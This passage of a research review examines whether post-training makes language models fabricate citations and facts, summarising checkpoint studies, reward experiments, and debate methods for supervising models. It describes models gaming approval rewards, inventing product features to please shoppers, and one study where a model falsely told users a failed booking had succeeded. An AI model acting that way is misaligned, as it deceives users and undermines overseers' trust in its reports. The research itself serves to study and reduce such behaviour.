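How realistic it is to withhold the passage from the reward model depends on the task. If a user supplies a document and asks about it, the document is part of the prompt, which a reward model normally sees. Leaving it out is then an avoidable mistake, and the repaired run suggests that correcting it makes a large difference. But many questions come without a document. If a user asks for statistics and the model answers from memory, an ordinary reward model has nothing to check the figures against. For invented statistics of this kind, the original setup may be closer to normal practice than the repaired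 one.

The human results also still stand as measurements, since Chandna and colleagues dispute only what caused them. People accepted more wrong answers from these trained models, and in at least some cases they cited evidence the models had invented as a reason. This is evidence that training on approval can produce wrong answers with more convincing support when neither the model nor the reward can draw on the source. The claim that RLHF generally has this effect needs evidence from better setups.

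Higher accuracy would not rule out the effect. In the repaired run, about 51 of every 100 answers were wrong before training and 28 after. If the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, people would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 answers before training and about 20 after. They would be slightly better off overall, but each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

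Researchers could still use the experiment to estimate how often the models invented quotations before and after training. A program could search each passage for the sentences the models put in quotation marks and count those that are missing. Neither team reports having done this.

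## Fabricated citations before and after post-training

Neither side in that dispute counted how often its models invented quotations. Naboulsi counted invented citations at every stage of training. Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, release a copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) after each training stage. Asking every checkpoint the same questions shows at which stage fabrication increases. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

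### Questions, models and prompts

The 900 questions are split equally among three domains, which are US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. In each domain, 100 questions concern well-known sources, 100 concern real but obscure ones, and 100 are unanswerable because they ask about a work that does not exist. The obscure sources have between 2 and 49 citations each. Naboulsi searched publication databases for every unanswerable item and rejected any that came close to a real title.

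The main analysis uses three model families from the Allen Institute for AI. Two are Tülu 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and the third is OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. Each family has four checkpoints: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the final release. For Tülu 3, the last training step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers.

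All twelve checkpoints answered each question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. One prompt was the question alone. Another asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The last didn't mention sources but asked for at least three substantial paragraphs, to test whether models invent more citations simply because they write more.

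### How Naboulsi identified fabrications

A language model extracted 40,840 citations from the answers, and a program looked them up in databases of publications and court decisions. The program's results matched Naboulsi's own labels on only 46% of a test sample, partly because the program could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from the databases. A second language model therefore searched the web for the 31,980 citations that the program had not confirmed. It classified a real work cited with the wrong year or journal as real, but a real title cited with a different paper's authors as fabricated.

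The program also confirmed some fabricated citations. Naboulsi checked 20 of the citations it had confirmed and found that eight were fabricated. The judge then re-examined 6,852 confirmed citations, in answers where a change could affect the result, and found that 27% were fabricated. The figures below include this correction. Without it, most of the main effects are smaller, but they are in the same direction.

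An answer counts as fabricated if it contains at least one fabricated citation. An answer that cites nothing counts as free of fabrication, and the main analysis excludes the few answers whose citations were all unverifiable. The judge did not assess whether a source supported the claim attached to it, so the study does not measure misgrounded claims.

The absolute rates are uncertain. In a sample of 150 citations, the judge flagged 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi labelled the whole sample alone, with no second labeller to compare against. Partway through the study, the share of citations the judge flagged rose from 37% to 49% and never returned to its earlier level, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so the comparison between stages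 is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Results by training stage

The table gives the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, across all questions and prompts.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

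In Naboulsi's statistical model, the fabrication rate on the obscure questions rises from 4.8% at the base stage to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the increase comes with SFT. The odds of fabrication (its probability divided by the probability of no fabrication) were 10.0 times the base models' odds after SFT, 17.1 times after DPO and 17.0 times at the final stage.

In each family, SFT accounts for most of the total rise (60–68%), but the preference stage, DPO, also matters, adding 12 to 16 percentage points. Naboulsi plays down the preference stage, mainly because the final two checkpoints barely differ. But the final stage of Tülu 3 rewards answers that a program can check, so the lack of a further rise there is weak evidence about the effect of preference training.

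The large jump at SFT comes before anyone has rated the model's own answers, which counts against the view that approval causes fabrication. The model may be learning from its examples that good answers contain references. However, Lambert reports that stronger models now write most example answers, and those models have usually been through preference training. SFT could therefore pass on a tendency that approval created in another model, though Naboulsi's data cannot test this.

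### More citations or worse citations

Base models rarely cite anything. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contain a citation, compared with 76.3% for its final release. Because base models cite so little, a low rate of fabricated citations is not evidence that they are honest. Naboulsi's counts, combined across the three families, show how often models cite and, separately, how often their answers with citations contain a fabrication.

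| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a citation | 15% | 61% | 80% | 80% |
| Of these, answers with a fabricated citation | 48% | 54% | 59% | 59% |
| Citations per citing answer | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The second row, which leaves out answers with only unverifiable citations, rises far less than the first. In fact, 7% of base models' answers and 47% of final models' answers contained a fabrication. If the base models had cited as often as the final models but kept their own 48% fabrication rate, their figure would have been about 39%. More frequent citing therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the increase, though this calculation is rough because the few questions on which base models do cite may be unusual.

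Even the rise from 48% to 59% may not mean that each citation became more likely to be fabricated. Citing answers contain more citations after post-training, so they have more chances to include a fabricated one. Naboulsi does not report the share of citations that were fabricated at each stage, and it can't be calculated from the published totals. If the citations in an answer were fabricated independently of each other and every citing answer had the average number, the share would be about 40% at all four stages. This estimate is probably too low, because the same method gives 46% for the final Tülu 3 8B model, while Naboulsi's count of 2,363 fabricated and 2,224 real citations gives 52%.

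Post-training therefore seems to have made these models cite sources much more often, without making their citations much less reliable. The share of answers that cite sources and contain no detected fabrication also rose, from about 8% to 33%. But a reader who never checks the references still gets many more answers with fake ones.

### Results by prompt

Asking for citations raised the post-trained models' estimated fabrication rate from 34.2% with the question alone to 73.7%, but lowered the base models' rate from 9.0% to 0.8%. The base models' rate fell because they mostly failed to follow the instruction and stopped citing sources.

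Asking for a long answer raised the post-trained models' rate to only about 45%, about 28 points below their rate when asked for citations. Length alone therefore explains only a small part of the effect, though ordinary instruction-following could explain the rest. On unanswerable questions, the order was reversed. Across all checkpoints, 68% of answers contained a fabrication when the models were asked for a long answer, compared with 61% when they were asked for citations.

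Telling models that uncertainty was acceptable had the opposite effect, as this table for all twelve checkpoints together shows.

| Question type | Question alone | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known source | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Obscure source | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 13.9% |

The rate fell by almost three quarters on obscure and unanswerable questions but by less than a third on well-known ones. The models also cited about half as often overall. If they had just become more reluctant to cite, the rate should have fallen by a similar proportion for all three types of question. They seem to have had some usable sign that they lacked a source, but did not act on it until the prompt allowed it. Both the incentive and capability accounts can explain this.

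Naboulsi later added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, bringing the analysis to fifteen models. Asking for citations raised the post-trained models' fabrication rate from 35.2% to 74.9%, almost the same as before. The Qwen base model's rate also rose, from 47.8% to 71.7%, but the other three base models all fabricated less when asked for citations.

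Naboulsi does not know why Qwen differs. Its pretraining data may have included many questions and instructions with answers, which some developers now add before post-training begins. If so, the labels "base" and "post-trained" would not cleanly separate models without such training from models with it. Either way, the Qwen result shows that a checkpoint released as a base model can fabricate citations at high rates.

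### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure questions, where a suitable source exists but is hard to recall. Models can rarely recall the right source for an obscure question and can never do so for an unanswerable one, so a simple lack of knowledge should have similar effects on both. A model that invents sources because training rewarded it should treat the two kinds of question differently, because only the obscure ones have a suitable source.

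The data did not support this. With each training stage, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure questions as on well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. In the fifteen-model analysis the figure was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), which points slightly the other way. The original plan called for 23 checkpoints. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size with twelve checkpoints, and an 83% chance with fifteen. Naboulsi chose the extra checkpoints after seeing the first null result, but fixed the rule for collecting them before generating any of their answers.

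Fabrication rose across all subjects, which is evidence against the idea that post-training teaches models to fabricate only on hard questions. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that rewarding answers without checking them encourages fabrication. If a reward model that cannot look anything up gives higher scores to answers with citations, it will do so on every subject, so fabrication should rise on easy questions as well as obscure ones.

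### A scorer that sees only the surface

Naboulsi built a simple scorer to test whether an evaluator who doesn't check sources would favour post-trained models. It uses four features of an answer: the number of citations, whether they follow a standard format, whether the author names look plausible, and whether the venues do. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models. In a test on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the final release, it scored the final release's answer higher in 86% of pairs.

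Almost all of this preference comes from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the scorer chose the post-trained one only 51.6% of the time. But 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, most likely because neither answer cited anything, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether well-formed fake references look better than badly formed ones.

The experiment shows that a reward based on counting sources would favour the models that fabricate more, but not that real rewards work this way. The scorer apparently learned to tell post-trained answers from base ones, not to predict human ratings, so its 86% doesn't estimate how often people would prefer the post-trained answer. Naboulsi also didn't change any model's reward, which is why the paper's answer to its question is "possibly, but not proven". In the remaining experiment, Naboulsi tries to detect fabricated citations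 from a model's internal activations, which concerns what the model represents rather than what caused it to fabricate them.

### Newer and larger models

The post-trained models in the main and fifteen-model analyses have between 8 and 72 billion parameters. Naboulsi tried a closed commercial model only in an exploratory pilot, so the rates may not apply to the leading systems of 2026. Post-training can probably also reduce fabrication. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave far fewer citations per answer than other models and had the lowest fabrication rates. It suggested that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident, but did not test this.

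*ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, compares four pairs of models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, each consisting of a 2025 model and its 2026 successor. The newer models cited much more. Fabricated references per answer increased in all four pairs, and several-fold in three, even where the share of references that were fake did not increase. This resembles the pattern in Naboulsi's data, although successive models differ in much more than post-training. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. Without the tools, the models may keep citing and invent references they would otherwise have looked up.

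### Other measures on the same checkpoints

Other researchers have tested the same Tülu 3 checkpoints for different faults. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked 22,267 short factual questions and counted wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability per token of at least 95%. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how much less often models summarised a document faithfully when a claim in it conflicted with their beliefs. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim most models accept and the other made a conflicting claim.

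| Tülu 3 8B | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a fabricated citation | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Confident wrong answers | 0.28% | 1.16% | 2.79% | 3.83% |
| Gap in faithful summaries | not reported | 6.3 points | 26.1 points | 23.2 points |

SFT adds the most to fabricated citations, while DPO adds the most to the other two faults. RLVR raises confident errors further and leaves the other measures roughly level. The pattern for citations therefore may not hold for all the other ways a model can support a wrong answer.

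Huang and colleagues counted confident errors in short answers, which had no invented support. "Confident" refers to the probabilities the models assigned to their words, not to a persuasive tone. Confident right answers also became more common, rising from 6.5% to 24.6% of all answers. But the share of confident answers that were wrong grew from about 4% to 13%, so confidence became a worse guide to accuracy. The exact figures need some caution because the paper's accuracy tables conflict. One table shows that post-training made a different model, Mistral-7B, less accurate, while another shows that it made Mistral-7B more accurate on both question sets.

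Zahraei and colleagues studied altered content rather than invented details, but a summary that reverses its source is a misgrounded claim. When the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model summarized documents about safety-related subjects, it stated the opposite of the source without flagging the change in 6.2% of summaries after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. The share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Visible hedging barely increased, so readers would have had little warning.

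They suggest that preference training penalises models for repeating harmful claims, even when the task is only to report them. In a controlled run that left safety data out of training, faithfulness on these subjects improved by 7.5 points at the DPO stage, which supports part of that explanation. But the Tülu 3 reward model still scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of safety-related pairs, so it did not simply reward distortion. Silent reversals were also almost absent from responses to real posts containing health misinformation (2 in 4,592), where models usually softened the claim instead. The 46.9% figure therefore probably depends on the formal, authoritative style of the test documents.

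### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Two papers provide evidence against the idea that post-training makes models fabricate by discouraging them from admitting ignorance. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets on when models should decline to answer, found that the Tülu 3 checkpoints became better at declining through SFT and DPO in most scenarios. The main exception was questions that left out necessary context, where declining dropped sharply at SFT. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction tuning makes models choose an "Unknown" option too often, including on questions they should be able to answer.

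The two post-training stages that most increased the fabrication rates Naboulsi reported also generally made Tülu 3 more likely to decline to answer. This suggests that its fake citations come less from a general failure to say when it doesn't know than from a tendency to add references to the answers it does give.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR) seems to make models decline to answer less often. *AbstentionBench* found this effect in Tülu 3. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model declined 30% of unanswerable mathematics problems before reinforcement fine-tuning and 8% afterward.

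### False facts in rewarded reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also reinforce invented details directly, even when a program checks the final answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded correct answers. The models reasoned at length before answering, and 25–55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false claim. If the final answer was right, the reward reinforced the whole text, including the false claims.

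The researchers collected false facts from rewarded answers and used multiple-choice questions to test later checkpoints on them. The models' tendency to pick the false fact rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with only 0.17 points for false facts the same models had produced on questions outside the training set. Retracting a falsehood later in the reasoning made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain on questions about facts they had invented.

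A model that picks a false option in a test might not volunteer it in an answer, and the five-point increase is modest. But this result is better evidence about the effect of reward than a comparison of released checkpoints, because it compares rewarded falsehoods with unrewarded ones. It may also explain why RLVR hardly changed Tülu 3's fabrication rate in Naboulsi's study. According to *AbstentionBench*, the RLVR stage used mathematics and instruction-following tasks, so the model would have had few chances to earn reward for an answer containing an invented reference.

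## Experiments that change what the reward pays for

Atmakuru and Goyal rewarded correct final answers and found that this also reinforced false claims in the reasoning. Other researchers have rewarded models for satisfying shoppers, persuading voters or making claims that pass a fact check, and then measured how many false or unfounded claims the models made. These experiments come closest to a causal test of the incentive and capability accounts.

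### Rewards for pleasing an audience

The largest effect comes from a simulated shop. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, a shopper wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support. The assistant had a table of product attributes, but the shopper could see only the prices. The table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, as lacking it, or with no value. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the shopper.

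When the table gave no value, the share of cases in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% after. The share in which it left the question open fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the table listed the feature as absent, false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

When the table has no value for a feature and the assistant says the product has it, the assistant has fabricated a specific. These cases therefore count inventions separately from other falsehoods, which is rare. The inventions are simple, since the assistant only had to say yes, not make up a study or a quotation. But a lack of knowledge alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because saying that the product lacked the feature would have been just as unfounded, and such claims fell from 16.8% to 5.8%. After training, the model guessed more often, and almost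 always gave the answer that would please the shopper.

Liang and colleagues also compared the model's claims with the probability it gave the same statements in multiple-choice questions. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two, so it is higher when claims depend less on those probabilities. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The evidence is indirect because a multiple-choice answer is also a model output.

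In the same paper, an AI judge flagged "unverified claims", meaning confident assertions without evidence, and found more of them after RLHF on all three sets of test questions. This broader measure is less useful here because a true statement without support can also count as unverified, and the people who labelled a sample of the texts barely agreed with one another.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, counted invented numbers more directly. They instructed Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts from source texts and to stay faithful to those sources. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, who chose between two versions of each piece. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, "text feedback", they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. For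 speeches and posts, GPT-4o checked whether the text contained any number missing from the source.

| Texts with a number absent from the source | Before training | Trained on preferred versions | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Speeches, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

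The abstract's figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is the Qwen result with text feedback, an increase from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Llama's posts improved. The increases for speeches are only slightly larger than the expected standard error, which is about one percentage point with 1,024 texts per model. El and Zou did not train a control model on randomly chosen versions, so fine-tuning itself may explain part of any change.

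In a repeat of the experiment, the audience was described by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies. The average change for speeches was zero, and invented numbers in posts increased in only one of four combinations of model and method. These results are therefore only weak evidence that audience approval generally increases invented numbers.

The check also can't count inventions exactly, because it would flag a true number that the model knew from elsewhere and miss an invented name or material. In one sales pitch, for example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou counted such cases separately, as misrepresentation, which rose for both models with both audiences but stayed below 4% of pitches on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices,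 but the experiment does not show whether invented details were the reason.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion in 76,977 UK adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a milder intervention than reinforcement learning because it does not change the language model itself.

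GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. They did not separate invented claims from other inaccuracies, such as exaggerations or falsehoods copied from a source.

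Selecting replies from two Llama 3.1 models for persuasion moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and added 1.15 claims per conversation, but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not significantly change persuasion.

People seem to have responded mainly to the number of claims. Across prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30-point shift in opinion. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6 claims) were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0% (about 0.9 claims) were inaccurate.

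Inaccurate claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims became slightly more common, but it was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

This suggests a more specific version of the incentive account, in which people reward an extra claim whether or not it is true. A model would then gain from inventing claims only when it has run out of true ones. This assumes that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, which the experiment did not establish.

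### Failures that the user cannot see

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but received an error message that the user could not see. The simulated users tended to respond badly when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant began telling them that the booking had succeeded. This setting closely resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' theoretical work.

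A false booking confirmation is an invented event rather than an invented figure or reference. GPT-4o mini labelled these confirmations separately from other evasions, such as ignoring the error and asking the user for more information. But the experiment does not show whether the model that gave them also invented supporting details, such as a confirmation number.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage users from making them, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough. Checking for one kind of falsehood can therefore lead a model to use a tactic that the check doesn't detect.

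In another setting, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to give such advice mainly to them. A model could similarly learn to invent details for users who never check them, but this experiment did not test that.

### Rewards for factual accuracy

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of two rewards in *FLAME*. They started each time from the same supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 2 70B and trained it with direct preference optimization on different sets of preferred answers. One set favoured answers that the model itself rated as following instructions well, and the other favoured answers in which more of the facts matched retrieved documents. The table gives the average number of correct and false facts per answer.

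| Preferences used in training | Biographies | Factual requests from Alpaca | Questions from FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.1 correct, 26.8 false | 16.7 correct, 29.0 false | 21.2 correct, 25.8 false |
| Instruction following | 24.6 correct, 35.0 false | 22.9 correct, 34.6 false | 28.1 correct, 26.8 false |
| Factual accuracy | 19.8 correct, 23.9 false | 17.5 correct, 19.0 false | 20.0 correct, 15.9 false |
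| Both | 23.7 correct, 30.3 false | 23.1 correct, 28.7 false | 27.1 correct, 23.3 false |

In biographies, the number of false facts rose by 31% with the instruction-following preferences and fell by 11% with the factual preferences. The number of correct facts also rose with the instruction-following preferences, so the share of facts that were correct fell only from 44.7% to 42.3%. That share rose on the Alpaca requests. Preferring helpful answers mainly produced more detailed answers, which contained more errors in total. Naboulsi's citation counts follow a similar pattern. The automated fact check did not distinguish invented details from other errors.

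A smaller experiment in *FLAME* supports the capability account. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer biographies written with access to retrieved documents over its own. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but after training, the model's false facts rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. As with supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, the model apparently learned to state details it had no basis for.

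### How one fact-checking reward works

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used automated fact-checking as a reward in reinforcement learning. They suspected that training on mathematics and coding had made reasoning models less factual. Evidence supported 44.7% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

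Their own model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes four answers to each question. A larger model splits each answer into separate claims, and the system searches Google for evidence on each claim. The larger model then decides whether the evidence supports it. The answer's reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the evidence supports. B is 1 if a model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average of the four, and less likely if it is below.

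The first term gives a simple rule for when to add a claim. If the claim has probability p of passing the check, adding it raises the expected score only if

p > F/(T + 1).

Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the current score. An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9, so an invented statistic would need more than a 90% chance of passing. If evidence supports only nine of 19 claims, the score is 0.45, and a claim with a 50% chance of passing would still be expected to raise it. This reward therefore discourages guessing most in answers that are already accurate. It also encourages the model to add any claim that is certain to pass, even if the claim isn't useful.

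Suppose a user asks how a new tram line affected local shops, and the model has learned nine relevant facts. The table compares four possible answers. The illustrative approval reward gives 0.05 points for each claim that looks relevant and cannot check anything. For the fact-checking reward, μ is 0.1 and the logarithm is natural. Its judge prefers the first two answers to the original model's because it cannot detect that some details are invented.

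| Answer | Approval reward | Fact-checking reward, λ = 0 | Fact-checking reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine true, relevant claims | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| The same nine and six invented ones | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| One true, relevant claim | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| The same nine and 20 true claims about trams in general | 0.45 | 0.97 | 1.31 |

The approval reward is highest for the answer with inventions. The fact-checking reward is highest for the honest answer when λ is 0, but for the padded one when λ is 0.1. A reward equal to just the share of supported claims, F/T, would be 1 for every answer except the one with inventions, including the answer with a single claim.

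Chen and colleagues trained models with several versions of the reward. The results below are averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
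| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version reduced unsupported claims. The last two rows differ only in the weight on detail, and raising that weight increased unsupported claims by a third, even though the reward still checked every claim. However, an unsupported claim may be an honest error, or a true statement for which the search found no evidence. Chen and colleagues also did not have people check the answers, partly because of the cost, though they used different models for training and for the final evaluation.

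### Saying less and padding

A model can become more accurate by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the most accurate of its own sampled answers. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but their number fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The "+ 1" in their reward discourages very short answers, since an answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.5.

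Some omission is desirable, because a shorter biography with fewer invented dates is better than a longer one with more. But a reward for accuracy alone does not distinguish leaving out an invention from leaving out a true but uncertain fact that the user needs. *FLAME* found that its final model wrote shorter biographies of obscure people but still wrote detailed ones of well-known people.

Padding is harder to notice because nothing in it is false. Early in the work by Chen and colleagues, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance reduced this problem in their experiments, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward of the same type and found that the relevance term had little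 influence. True claims that did not address the question appeared in about two fifths of long answers, and the reward rose with the number of such claims.

Models can also copy from the documents they receive. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking, because copied sentences pass a comparison with the source but may be less useful to readers. To remove trivially true claims, it checks each sentence against the question without the source. A sentence that the question alone supports adds no information from the source and should not earn credit for being well supported.

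*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a binary (pass-or-fail) reward based on retrieved evidence, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses as a comparison for its own method. Under this reward, padding cannot improve an answer that already passes. But unless the reward gives separate credit for detail, leaving out a doubtful claim is still safer than including it.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead rewards a model both for being truthful and for covering facts that its base model could already express correctly. This discourages omission without pushing the model to state facts it never learned, which was the problem in the smaller *FLAME* experiment. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also checks each sentence of the reasoning before an answer against evidence, so a response with a correct final answer may not earn full reward if its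 reasoning contains false claims.

### Rewards for admitting ignorance

For short questions, a reward can score "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. When it used a binary reward that scored abstaining the same as being wrong, abstention quickly fell almost to zero. With the three-way reward, the model continued to abstain on some questions.

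The three-way reward can also make a model abstain too often. Suppose a model gives four answers to a hard question, three wrong and one "I don't know". Their average reward is −0.75, so abstaining scores 0.75 points above average and training makes it more common. If all four answers are later "I don't know", each earns the average reward, so training favours none of them and the model stops discovering questions it could learn to answer. *KARL* (2026) observed such a collapse early in training, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation.

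The second paper presents this as a caveat to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend. A penalty for wrong answers may give the right incentive to a model whose confidence already matches its accuracy, but be a poor way to train one. The paper's proposed remedy resembles methods that have the model state its confidence along with its answer, then reward both correctness and well-calibrated confidence.

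### Support for the incentive account

These experiments support the claim that false and unsupported details depend on the reward. *FLAME* started from the same model and moved the number of false facts in opposite directions on all three sets of questions. Chen and colleagues changed a single weight and got more unsupported claims. The simple capability account does not explain either result.

The evidence that human approval rewards invented support is weaker. Liang and colleagues found a very large increase in unfounded product claims, but they compared a model before and after RLHF rather than training it with two different rewards. In *FLAME*, a model supplied the preferences, and models also simulated the audiences in the studies by El and Zou and by Williams and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the responses of real people, but they used their reward to choose among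 replies, without retraining the model. Wen and colleagues did train on human judgments, but they did not count invented details.

Fact-checking rewards could suppress guessing that a model learned during pretraining, so their success also does not show that training on human approval caused the original problem. A more decisive test, which none of these experiments ran, would train copies of one model on human approval with and without fact-checking, then count invented figures, names and quotations separately from other errors.

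## Debate and question-answering experiments that verify quotations

Besides using fact-checking as a reward during training, researchers can check evidence just before a person judges it. The simplest way is to have a program compare each quotation with its source, as several debate experiments do.

In these experiments, a judge has to answer a question about a story without reading it. The judge learns about the story only from advisers who have read it, and at least some of them argue for a wrong answer. The researchers withhold the story to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

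If nobody checked the quotations, a dishonest adviser could make up a sentence that settled the question. An opponent could object that the sentence is not in the story, but the judge could not tell who was right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

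### Debate and consultancy

In a *debate*, two advisers argue for different answers and a judge picks one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems this way, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. In *consultancy*, the judge questions a single adviser, the consultant, who has to defend the right answer half of the time and a wrong one the other half. The judge does not know which.

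*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person rates answers from one source and cannot tell true answers from false but plausible ones. Consultancy is harsher than ordinary RLHF, where nobody instructs the model to defend wrong answers. Both debaters and consultants can use verified quotations, so comparing the two shows the value of an informed opponent but not the value of verification.

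### Accuracy with verified quotations

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The questions came from the hardest part of *QuALITY* and concerned science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were verbatim. Judges decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.

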